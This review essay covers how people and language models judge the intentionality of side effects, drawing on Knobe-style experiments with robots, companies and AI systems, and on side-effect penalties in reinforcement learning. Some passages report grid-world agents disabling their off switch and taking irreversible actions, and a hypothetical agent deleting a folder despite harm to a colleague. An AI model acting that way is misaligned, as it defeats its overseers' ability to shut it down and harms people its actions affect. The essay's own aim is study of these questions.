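| With mental terms | Robot | No difference | Higher for bad consequences |
| Without mental terms | Human | Higher for good consequences | More praise for good than blame for bad |
| Without mental terms | Robot | Higher for good consequences | More praise for good than blame for bad |

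When the vignettes contained mental terms, people held the robot more responsible for bad consequences but didn't think it had acted more intentionally. This is some evidence against the view that a wish to blame someone leads people to exaggerate how intentional the harm was. But people who think robots can't do anything intentionally would give low ratings of intentionality in both cases, so blaming the robot more would do little to raise those ratings.

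The two studies conflict less than they seem to. O'Reilly's experiments used iCub, a child-sized humanoid, and neither research team found the usual asymmetry in judgments of intentionality for a humanoid robot. The other team did find it for an android, which O'Reilly and colleagues didn't test. Appearance and wording could both matter because they affect how readily people think of a robot as having a mind. In O'Reilly's wider series of experiments, vignettes with mental terms made people more inclined to explain the robot's behavior by beliefs and goals. Participants who first read a description of iCub also held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but those who first saw pictures of a humanoid did not. Perhaps those who read the description imagined a more humanlike robot than the one in the pictures.

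A story's content can also change how much of a mind people see in a robot. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that emotional information about robots can make them seem more intentional, in people's ratings and in automatic brain responses. To separate these influences, researchers could give people the same story about a humanoid or an android, with and without mental terms, and ask how much of a mind they think the robot has.

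The reversal in the vignettes without mental terms is more surprising because it also occurred for humans. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people interpret an action charitably when nothing in the story suggests a guilty state of mind. However, removing the agent's indifference is unlikely to be enough to produce the reversal, since most people still said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally when Utikal and Fischbacher left out his remark about not caring.

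What the agent knows probably matters more. If a story doesn't say that the agent foresaw the harm, readers can treat the harm as an accident and a good result as the agent's goal. The stories that people invented for Skulmowski and colleagues had the same pattern. If this explanation is right, the reversal doesn't involve foreseen side effects, so it doesn't contradict the original finding. The reversal in praise and blame is harder to interpret, because it could partly come from the clearer question.

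### Companies and other groups

Companies are a useful comparison because they don't have a single mind either. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) replaced the chairman with a board, which hears the same prediction and gives the same reply in the plural ("We don't care at all"). They then changed the story to make it harder for readers to think only about individual people. The table shows average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 8, that the group harmed or helped the environment intentionally.

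| Group | Participants | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board that says it doesn't care | 65 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Board whose members all personally oppose the program | 102 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Board with a named chairman who announces the decision | 103 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| ACME Inc., with no people mentioned | 206 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Blame and praise followed the same pattern. On average, another 75 people rated the board that said it didn't care 7.2 for blame and 3.5 for praise, and ACME 7.1 for blame and 4.1 for praise.

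The ACME story is especially relevant to robots because it hardly describes a mind. In the story, "data suggested" that a new program would raise profits and harm (or help) the environment, and the company started the program in line with its business policies. The asymmetry remains even though nobody says anything or expresses an attitude. However, the story does imply that the company had advance warning of the side effect, which fits the idea that O'Reilly and colleagues' reversal came from removing foresight rather than indifference.

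The lack of a single mind therefore can't explain why the asymmetry is absent for humanoid robots. But a company is made up of people, and participants may be judging those people rather than the company. To check this, Michael and Szigeti told 411 people about a board with three named members, who either supported or opposed the program. The board's rules prevented their personal views from affecting the decision. Participants rated the board's harm as more intentional than its help (7.0 and 4.6), and rated the three members similarly (6.7 and 4.4). When the members opposed the program, ratings of their intentionality were 0.9 points lower, but ratings of the board's were only 0.4 points lower. The asymmetry for the board also remained after the researchers controlled for each participant's judgments of the members. Michael and Szigeti conclude that people see groups as agents in their own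 right.

Researchers who later reanalyzed these data were less convinced. When the members had opposed the program, 48% of participants gave the board and its members the same rating for intentionality, and only 34% gave the board a higher one. In the researchers' own version of the study, with 650 people, the members' opposition lowered the board's rating by 1.2 points, as we would expect if many participants were thinking about the members when they rated the board.

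The same team repeated the ACME experiment with 289 Americans and added questions about what the company knew and believed:

| ACME … | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| did it intentionally | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| knew it was doing it | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| believed it was doing it | 6.7 | 6.1 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the gap for intentionality was half as large as in the original experiment. In 2018 Masaharu Mizumoto found an asymmetry without using any story, by asking people how correct or natural it sounds to combine "intentionally" with various verbs. If "intentionally harmed" sounds better than "intentionally helped", people could give the usual answers about ACME without thinking of it as having a mind. The questions about knowledge and belief were meant to address this concern.

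However, this linguistic explanation doesn't fit the results for robots. A preference for the phrase "intentionally harmed" should produce the asymmetry whether the subject is a company or a humanoid, but the asymmetry is absent for humanoids. This suggests that people take into account what kind of agent they are judging.

### Blame when an AI system does harm

Researchers have studied blame for AI systems much more than intentionality. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reviews experiments in which people readily blame robots. For example, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms. Most philosophers, however, think that blaming a robot makes no sense.

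Some of this research uses runaway-trolley stories like Machery's, in which the death on the side track is a foreseen side effect. People tend to blame humans more for diverting the trolley and robots more for failing to divert it. So they seem more willing to accept a harmful side effect from a machine when its action brings a greater benefit, and less willing to excuse the machine for not acting. A robot's appearance also matters. In one of Malle's experiments, people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for not diverting the trolley, but placed more blame on agents that looked more mechanical.

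Stuart and Kneer's own experiment comes closer to the chairman's situation. "Jarvis" manages a farming company's potato fields. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis uses a new fertilizer that increases the yield but pollutes the groundwater, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. If the season is dry, many people become seriously ill, but if it is rainy, the rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody is affected. Each of 513 Americans read one of the twelve versions.

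People judged the action about equally wrong whoever Jarvis was, and whether Jarvis knew mattered most for both wrongness and blame. They also attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human. When offered more cautious descriptions, such as that the robot "had information" or that it "knew" in quotation marks, they didn't prefer them for the robot. On average, they rejected the claim that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water for each of the three agents.

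When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because worse outcomes usually increase blame or leave it unchanged.

There is good evidence that the outcome affected blame differently for different agents (p < .001). The evidence that harm lowered blame for the robot is much weaker (p = .047 when the robot knew about the pollution and p = .078 when it didn't). The researchers hadn't predicted this effect, and only about 43 people read each version. Stuart and Kneer also cite a study by Hong in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, especially when the harm was greater. The inverse outcome effect therefore needs replication.

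If the effect is real, Stuart and Kneer think it may come from people looking for a human to blame. Blaming the robot does no damage when nobody is hurt, but when people are seriously ill, it could let the responsible humans escape blame. Alternatively, we may use blame to teach someone to behave better or to make an example of them, and after a disaster we may want to do this to a person rather than a machine. These explanations imply that participants blamed somebody else more when the harm occurred. The questions were only about Jarvis, so the experiment can't show whether they did.

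Stuart and Kneer also warn that if people blamed a robot less after serious harm, and the robot learned from their blame, it could learn to prefer actions with a higher risk of harm.

The experiment doesn't directly test the side-effect effect, because it compares a bad outcome with a nearly neutral one rather than a good one. A direct test would need a case in which the fertilizer cleans the groundwater as a side effect. Researchers could then see whether people deny the robot credit, as they deny it to the helpful chairman.

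### Harm, intention and accidents

César Hidalgo and colleagues compared how 5,904 Americans reacted to humans and machines across dozens of scenarios, randomly assigning each participant to read about one or the other. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, they conclude that people judge machines mainly by how much harm they do, but judge humans by harm and intention together. They also found that people tend to see either a lot of intention or very little in a human's actions, while their ratings of a machine's intention cluster around a single level.

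Suppose, for example, that condemnation equals harm, on a scale from 0 to 10, multiplied by perceived intention, on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, an action does 8 units of harm, and people see an intention of 0.1 in a human's accident and 0.9 in a human's deliberate act. Their condemnation of the human is then 0.8 for the accident and 7.2 for the deliberate act. If they see an intention of 0.4 in a machine in both cases, their condemnation of the machine is 3.2 each time. They judge the machine more harshly than the human for an accident and more leniently for an act that looks deliberate, which is the pattern Hidalgo and colleagues report.

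This helps explain O'Reilly and colleagues' results for vignettes with mental terms. If people judge machines by harm, they should hold a robot more responsible for a bad side effect than for a good one, even though they see the same amount of intention in both. It also suggests that people would blame a machine less than the chairman for the same side effect, since most people think he caused the harm intentionally. This account doesn't fit the inverse outcome effect, because it predicts more blame for more harm.

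### Credit for a driving assistant

In some cases people give an AI system more credit than blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car has an AI assistant that warns of danger by speaking or by making the steering wheel vibrate. The assistant is on or off, and the car crashes or avoids crashing. Participants rated whether they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the assistant was on instead of off.

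| Outcome | Driver's responsibility | Assistant's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | −28 | +47 |
| No crash | −43 | +137 |

When the assistant was on, people held it 86 points more responsible for avoiding a crash than for having one. They held the driver nearly equally responsible for both outcomes. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, and people consistently described it as a tool.

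Preventing crashes is the purpose of a warning system, not a side effect, so this result doesn't reverse the usual asymmetry in blame and praise, even though it looks like it does. The assistant does its job by giving the warning, whether or not the driver avoids the crash, so it makes sense to blame the driver more if the warning fails to prevent one. A test of side effects would need an outcome that the assistant isn't designed to produce, such as its vibrations soothing or waking a sleeping baby.

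In a follow-up experiment, 194 people read the crash story with a warning system that didn't use AI. People didn't hold the system more responsible when it was switched on, and they didn't hold the driver significantly less responsible. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with a tool only when it contains AI. The experiment supports this for blame, but it didn't include a version in which the crash is avoided, so people might give an ordinary warning system as much credit as an AI one for preventing a crash.

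Longin and colleagues also note that in earlier research, people blamed highly human-like robots more than they praised them, but did not do so with simple computers. This pattern resembles Kegel and Ghanem's finding for the android and the humanoid, and suggests that a single result for "AI" may not hold for every kind of system.

### Who else gets the blame

A side effect of an AI system usually involves several people, such as the user, the user's employer and the developer. In the driving experiment, some responsibility moved from the driver to the assistant. In organizations, it may instead move to people higher up the chain of command, which Hidalgo and colleagues found tends to happen when organizations delegate work to AI. Li and colleagues found in 2016 that giving a car more autonomy increased blame mainly for the manufacturer and the government.

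*It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports an experiment with about 100 people in which participants who were led to see more of a mind in an AI held it more responsible and the company less responsible. Both effects were fairly small and only just significant on one-tailed tests (p = .04 and .045), so they are tentative. If they hold up, a company could reduce its share of the blame by describing its product as though it thinks and decides.

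But people can blame a machine and still think that a human would be more responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compares judgments of human and robot pilots in the United States, Japan and Germany. People in all three countries thought the action was about equally wrong whoever performed it, but they held the robot less responsible than the human. This difference in responsibility was about twice as large in Germany as in the United States. Overall, the robot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

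*The AI Double Standard* (2024) concludes that people judge AIs in general by what one of them does. Participants read about a human or a chatbot that did something immoral or neutral. The immoral act made people see the chatbot as more of an agent of wrongdoing, and this effect was larger than for a human who did the same. A harmful side effect could therefore damage trust in AI systems that weren't involved. The study compared immoral acts only with neutral ones, so we don't know whether a good deed would improve other AIs' reputations as much.

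### What users will tolerate

In these experiments, people judge events after they happen, but developers also need to know which side effects users will tolerate. AI researchers use "negative side effects" to mean unwanted effects that a system isn't instructed to avoid. The term is broader than philosophers' "side effect" because it includes effects the system doesn't foresee.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) reports a survey about side effects that don't threaten anyone's safety. The researchers recruited 500 people online for a preliminary questionnaire and invited 300 of them to take the survey. Of those who answered about a household robot, 77% would tolerate its side effects. For a self-driving car, 88% would tolerate mild effects, such as a bumpy ride from driving fast through potholes, but only 57% would tolerate more severe ones, such as hard braking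 at a stop sign. The researchers conclude that users generally accept side effects that are neither severe nor dangerous, but want as few as possible. The researchers also asked whether people would change their surroundings to reduce the harm, for example by covering a rug that a robot might dirty.

The exact percentages may not apply to users in general, because the researchers invited only people over 30. They thought younger participants were more likely to answer carelessly. The two driving examples also differ in more than severity, since hard braking can alarm passengers or surprise the driver behind. And people may be willing to tolerate a side effect but still blame someone for it. For example, someone may keep using a robot that scratches the floor and still expect the manufacturer to pay for the damage.

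The survey was about unwanted effects, so it doesn't show whether users value a helpful side effect as much as they mind a harmful one. Kegel and Ghanem, like O'Reilly and colleagues, included good effects, but they asked who acted intentionally or was responsible, not what users want from a product. To compare these reactions, researchers could ask people how much extra they would pay for a cleaning robot that also happens to freshen the air, and how large a discount they would want for one that leaves an equally noticeable bad smell.

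Few studies test how people judge the side effects of current AI agents, which can write software, use websites and send messages with little supervision. Most of the experiments described here use imaginary robots or cars. Newer surveys tend to use broader questions. For example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes questions about whether AI is good or bad for society and how far testing can prevent unexpected outcomes, but these don't concern a particular action by a particular system.

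Researchers could easily adapt the chairman experiment to AI. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to free up storage space. The agent notes in its log that deleting a certain folder will also slow down (or speed up) a colleague's work, and that its instructions mention only storage. It then deletes the folder. Other participants would read the same story about a human assistant. All participants would say whether the agent or assistant intentionally slowed down or sped up the colleague's work, and how much blame or credit the agent or assistant, the manager and, in the AI version, the developer deserve.

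## How language models judge side effects

A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, may be used to judge an AI agent's side effects. For example, a developer with thousands of agent logs to check could ask a second model whether the agent slowed down a colleague's work on purpose. Because that model learned from text people wrote, it may share the human asymmetry. The developer might then read a report of sabotage when the agent had only ignored a side effect.

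Whether this would be a fault depends partly on whether the asymmetry is an error in people. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) points out that a model subject to the same moral influences as people would judge others' minds more as people do. But it adds that we may want models with more responsibility to be more objective, so that how good or bad an outcome is doesn't bias their judgments of what someone intended.

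Some tests of AI agents leave less room for the asymmetry by asking narrower questions than "Did the agent do it intentionally?" *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which measures harm done by coding agents, counts an outcome as unintended if it falls outside what the user meant to allow, the user didn't ask for it, and a careful agent could have done the task without it. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) asks whether a harm is a believable result of an ambiguous instruction, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 100 (for example, permanent loss of data). Both tests cover only harm, so they can't show whether a judge treats helpful side effects differently.

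### Before and after finetuning

The two main stages of building a language model are pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next piece of text, and then finetuning, which teaches it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested models from three families (Llama, Mistral and Gemma) before and after finetuning.

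The study used 80 short stories based on Ngo and colleagues' material, 40 with a bad side effect and 40 with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care at all. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths. Each model rated every story 283 times, with some randomness in how it chose its answers. The table gives the average ratings and the models' sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

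| Model | Pretrained: bad / good | Gap | Finetuned: bad / good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.63 / 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 / 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2B | 3.56 / 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 / 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 27B | 4.83 / 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 / 3.76 | 6.07 |

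The pretrained models rated bad and good side effects as almost equally intentional, but every finetuned model rated the bad ones as clearly more intentional. In five of the six models, finetuning also raised the ratings for good side effects, though by less than for bad ones.

For comparison, Raimondi and colleagues cite an experiment by Zucchelli and others in which people averaged 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones, a gap of 3.15. Only the two larger Gemma models clearly exceeded this gap, although Raimondi and colleagues say that language models often amplify human biases. The gaps for Llama and Mistral were about half the human one. The human figures come from just 22 people who rated 20 of the 80 stories, and Raimondi and colleagues treat the comparison as a rough reference point.

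The effect grew with model size across the three Gemma models, but the larger Llama had a slightly smaller gap than the smaller one, so the results only partly support their claim that the effect grows with size. The increase from finetuning was statistically significant in every model, but this came from repeating the same stories 283 times. Repetition gives a more precise measure of how a model answers those stories, but it can't show whether the model would answer new ones the same way.

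The pretrained models may hardly have been judging intentionality at all, so I'm not convinced that they judged it without bias. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average 5 for both kinds of story, and its average over 40 stories would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. The pretrained versions of the three main models (Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 9B) were not far from this, with averages between 3.6 and 5.6 and standard deviations of about 0.6.

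Raimondi and colleagues suggest instead that pretraining leaves a weak asymmetry and that finetuning strengthens it by rewarding consistent judgments. To decide between these explanations, researchers could test the pretrained models on easy cases, such as one person who breaks a window to get into a house and another who breaks it by tripping and falling against it. If a model rates both people alike, researchers can't use its equal ratings for good and bad side effects to judge whether it is biased.

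### Looking for the effect inside the network

These models process text in a series of layers. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own results to it. Raimondi and colleagues looked for the asymmetry there in four steps:

1. They ran each story through a model and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the last position before the model gives its rating.
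2. They averaged these recordings over the 40 bad stories and over the 40 good ones, and calculated the difference at each layer.
3. They did this for the pretrained and the finetuned version of each model. The differences were small throughout the pretrained models but large in the middle and later layers of the finetuned ones.
4. They then ran the same story through both versions and, at one layer, replaced the finetuned model's residual stream with the pretrained model's. The remaining finetuned layers worked from the replacement and produced a rating. They repeated this for each layer separately.

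The fourth step, layer patching, tests whether the differences affect the ratings. At the most effective layer, patching reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral 7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that finetuning puts the bias in a specific set of layers and that changing a single layer can remove it.

This conclusion is too strong, because the residual stream carries forward the output of all the earlier layers. Replacing it at layer 15, for example, creates a model that is pretrained up to layer 15 and finetuned after that. The experiment therefore shows only that the later finetuned layers don't produce the asymmetry on their own when they receive a pretrained model's input, not that any one layer contains it.

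Raimondi and colleagues report the gap after patching but not the two average ratings behind it. A gap of zero could mean that the patched model judges both kinds of side effect by the same standard, or that it gives every story the same number. A useful correction would remove the gap while leaving the model able to tell deliberate harm from an accident.

The patched models' average scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but some individual scores changed more. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 56% to 46%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 53% to 59%. Both changes brought Mistral close to the pretrained model's scores (43% and 59%). Patching seems to have undone much of the finetuning as well as the asymmetry.

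*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) points out that a part of a network that affects a moral answer might respond to moral content, to any judgment about what someone should do (including etiquette or prudence), or just to a particular word. The paper therefore compares moral prompts with prompts about other norms in 14 models. Raimondi and colleagues compared only stories with bad effects and stories with good ones, which differ in all of these ways, so their comparison does not separate the three possibilities.

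### Models in place of Knobe's participants

Researchers have also given models Knobe's own stories, mainly to find out whether a model can stand in for human participants. In an early attempt, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times on each of 14 studies from the Many Labs 2 project (*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*). In six of the studies, including the chairman experiment, the model gave the same answer in all or nearly all runs, so they couldn't make the statistical comparison they had planned.

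Later models had a milder form of this problem. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight vignette studies about other minds, morality and law with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. They found that the models tended to exaggerate the effects seen in people, partly because the models' answers varied less than people's.

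In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments, including Knobe's stories about the chairman and the lieutenant. They kept his sample sizes and asked models the same yes-or-no questions. In some versions, they also told the model to act as a human participant, sometimes with an age, a gender and a life story.

Their main score measures whether people and models support the same conclusion. Each set of data is converted into a probability that the effect exists, *p* for people and *q* for the model, and the score is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If *p* is 0.999 and *q* is 0.97, the score is about 0.97. The full version also accounts for the effect's direction, so a model that rated help as more intentional than harm would score near zero.

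Four models averaged 0.968 on Knobe's experiments, so they reproduced the asymmetry almost every time. That was far above the 0.397 average for single models across all 12 experiments and the same four models' score of 0.352 on a game about trusting a stranger with money.

But this score doesn't measure the size of the effect. A model would score close to 1 if it called the harm and the help intentional about as often as Knobe's participants did, but also if it called the harm intentional in every run and the help in none. Liu and colleagues score effect size separately, and the best result across the 12 experiments was 0.265, while a perfect human replication would average about 0.93. So a model can predict whether people show an asymmetry without accurately predicting how large it is.

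Neither *HumanStudy-Bench* nor Raimondi and colleagues tested the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, though a developer might well choose one of those to judge another system. *HumanStudy-Bench* tested ten models, including small or fast ones from those companies (GPT 5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast). The others, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Next 80b, have publicly available weights, as do all the models that Raimondi and colleagues tested.

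### A learned concept or a familiar story

When a model gives the usual answers about the chairman, it may have learned how people use "intentionally", or it may be repeating training text about a famous story. The story is easy to find online, for instance on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, where it appears alongside the results of a replication by students.

Liu and colleagues tested the second possibility by rewriting the stories. Paraphrasing them lowered the average score from 0.968 to 0.924, and replacing names with general descriptions lowered it to 0.916. They also asked models whether they recognized the source. DeepSeek V3.2 identified it in every run and GPT OSS 120b in only 5% of runs, yet both scored above 0.99. Both models usually recognized the trust game but did badly on it. Liu and colleagues conclude that recognizing an experiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for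 reproducing its results.

This is good evidence that the models don't depend on Knobe's exact wording, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on his story, because the chairman story contains hardly any names to replace and both rewritten versions keep its plot. A model may also have learned the usual answer without being able to say where it comes from. The trust game isn't a good comparison, because a model must produce a realistic spread of amounts of money to reproduce its results, but can reproduce the chairman result by remembering one "yes" and one "no". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't exclude every way earlier exposure could affect the answers.

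The 80 stories are better evidence that models apply something more general than a remembered answer, since most are much less famous than the chairman story. But they all come from published research and follow a similar pattern, in which someone knows about an effect and doesn't care. A third possibility is that models might give a high rating whenever a question contains words like "kill", regardless of what the person knew or wanted, because finetuning teaches them to react strongly to harm.

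New stories would help to separate these possibilities, as long as they change more than the setting. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) avoided familiar material by using newly rewritten stories and studies whose data weren't yet public. It also cites earlier work in which GPT-4 did better than children aged 7 to 10 on standard tests of understanding other minds, but did worse when researchers rewrote some of the tests. For side effects, three changes would be especially useful:

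- **The agent's attitude.** Far fewer people call the harm intentional when the chairman thinks it unfortunate than when he doesn't care. A model that has learned the human concept should show a similar drop, but one that reacts to harmful words shouldn't.
- **The norm.** An invented rule could make the same harmless effect forbidden in one story and required in another. People tend to call the effect more intentional when it breaks the rule. A model that does the same can't be relying on words for harm, because the effect is identical in both stories.
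- **Foresight.** If nobody could have known about a terrible effect, people should call it unintentional. A high rating from a model would suggest that it is reacting to how bad the outcome is.

Neither Raimondi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues made any of these changes. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) shows one way to do it. Its first study systematically varies what a character believes, what he wants and the drawbacks of each action for him, then checks whether GPT-4o's predictions of his behavior are what we would expect if it combined these facts consistently. Researchers could vary the chairman's knowledge, his attitude and the norm in the same way. They could also give the same new stories to people, since we need human judgments of each story to tell whether a model follows the human concept there.

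## Whether an AI impact measure should weigh harm and benefit differently

A model that reviews an agent's logs can judge side effects only after they have happened, but developers would rather have agents that avoid the bad ones. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in ways that earn a high score, called its reward. If a cleaning robot's reward mentions only dust, the robot has no reason to go around a vase, and nobody can list everything it shouldn't break. Researchers have therefore proposed impact measures, which put a number on how much an agent changes the world, and side-effect penalties, which subtract that number from the reward:

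total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the baseline is a reference point for measuring change, not a standard of good performance. The formula therefore leaves open whether the penalty should be as large for improvements as for harms. People blame agents for harmful side effects but give them little credit for helpful ones, so a designer might likewise want to penalize harmful changes more than beneficial ones.

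### How two existing penalties treat gains and losses

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. A state is a complete description of a situation, such as the robot standing by the door with the vase intact. Its reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if the agent can never get there, and usually lower the more steps it takes. The penalty is:

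*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline state, *R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of state *x* from *s*, and the sum covers all *N* states. Because of the "max", a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing to the penalty and can't cancel out a loss elsewhere.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some extra goals, which the agent isn't asked to pursue, and the penalty is the total change in how well the agent could achieve them:

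penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how much reward for extra goal *i* the agent could expect to collect if it took action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The vertical bars stand for absolute value, so a gain of 3 adds as much to the penalty as a loss of 3. Turner and colleagues multiply the penalty by λ, divide it by a scaling factor (typically the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)), and subtract the result from the task reward.

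Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot breaks a vase:

| Extra goal | Attainable if the robot does nothing | Attainable after it breaks the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the vase | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Cross the room quickly | 10 | 12 | +2 |

Attainable utility preservation adds the loss of 6 and the gain of 2 to get 8, then divides by 20 to get 0.4. A version that counted only losses would start from 6. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two penalties have the same general form, and that designers can choose what to add up independently of whether they count all changes or only decreases.

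Although it seems odd, Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, but if it disables the switch, it could still score 10 on each of two extra goals. Disabling the switch is therefore a gain of about 20. Their penalty includes this gain in full, while a penalty on losses alone would leave it out.

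They tested this in five small grid worlds. A losses-only variant did well in four of them but disabled the off switch in the fifth, while the full version passed all five. A variant that counted gains but looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch, because most of the gain came later.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between losses-only and symmetric penalties when the baseline was doing nothing. When the baseline was the starting state, agents left the switch alone under every penalty, although an agent with a starting-state baseline had disabled it in Turner and colleagues' experiment. The starting state is still a poor baseline. In another test, agents using it took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to keep a hungry customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalizing all changes can hinder desirable changes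 more than penalizing only losses.

### Lost options and moral harm

Relative reachability counts lost options and ignores gained ones. This differs from the side-effect effect, despite the resemblance, because losing an option can be good or bad. The measure counts the many states that become unreachable when an agent destroys the last sample of a deadly virus, though most people would approve of the act. It ignores the new states that become reachable when an agent publishes instructions for making the virus. Similarly, a program that fills a city with smog for a month may remove few options in the long run, while one that seals a leaking mine removes some permanently.

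The gains that attainable utility preservation penalizes are gains in what the agent can do, not benefits in the moral sense. They may leave people worse off, for example when the agent can no longer be switched off. Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random, so the goals contain no information about what people value, yet as few as five were enough to produce cautious behavior. Their symmetric penalty therefore doesn't express the view that helping is as bad as harming.

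*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives an example of the problem with a measure that ignores whether effects are harmful. An AI system runs a chemical plant and can choose among several reactions. Its penalty depends on the total mass of waste, so it may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing λ, the penalty's weight, doesn't help, because the plant stops running if λ is high and may still release the toxic waste if λ is lower.

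### Defining intention without good or bad

An impact measure concerns what changed, whereas participants in the chairman experiment judged what someone did intentionally. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for AI agents without reference to good or bad. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent as the one it took.

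In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The full definition also covers agents that act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone.

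By this test, neither of Knobe's chairmen intends the environmental effect, because each would start the program for the profit even if the same effect were certain to happen without it. Most people also say that the chairman didn't "intend" the harm when researchers ask, but they say he harmed the environment "intentionally". Ward and colleagues call their notion direct intent and contrast it with indirect intent, which also includes nearly certain side effects. Indirect intent doesn't produce the asymmetry between harm and benefit either, because both chairmen were told what would happen.

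*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) models the intention that observers infer as a function of whether the outcome is good or bad, and cites the Knobe effect as evidence. Its formula describes how people decide whether an agent intended something, so it is compatible with the other formula, which states what it takes for an agent to intend something. A developer needs the other formula to know what an agent was aiming at, and this one to predict complaints.

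Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version of their test, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behavior. They tried it on GPT-4. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. By this test, the model's first answer was aimed at getting the user an ambulance.

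The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that the model translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. It seems more likely that the extra sentence made the model detect that the text was about explosives. A fair test has to guarantee the outcome without giving the agent any other reason to change its behavior.

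### A plan with a harmful or a helpful side effect

To see what difference symmetry makes, suppose a plan earns an agent 10 points and either lowers or raises some environmental value by 4, with λ set to 1.

| Penalty | Value falls by 4 | Value rises by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Symmetric | 6 | 6 |
| Losses only | 6 | 10 |
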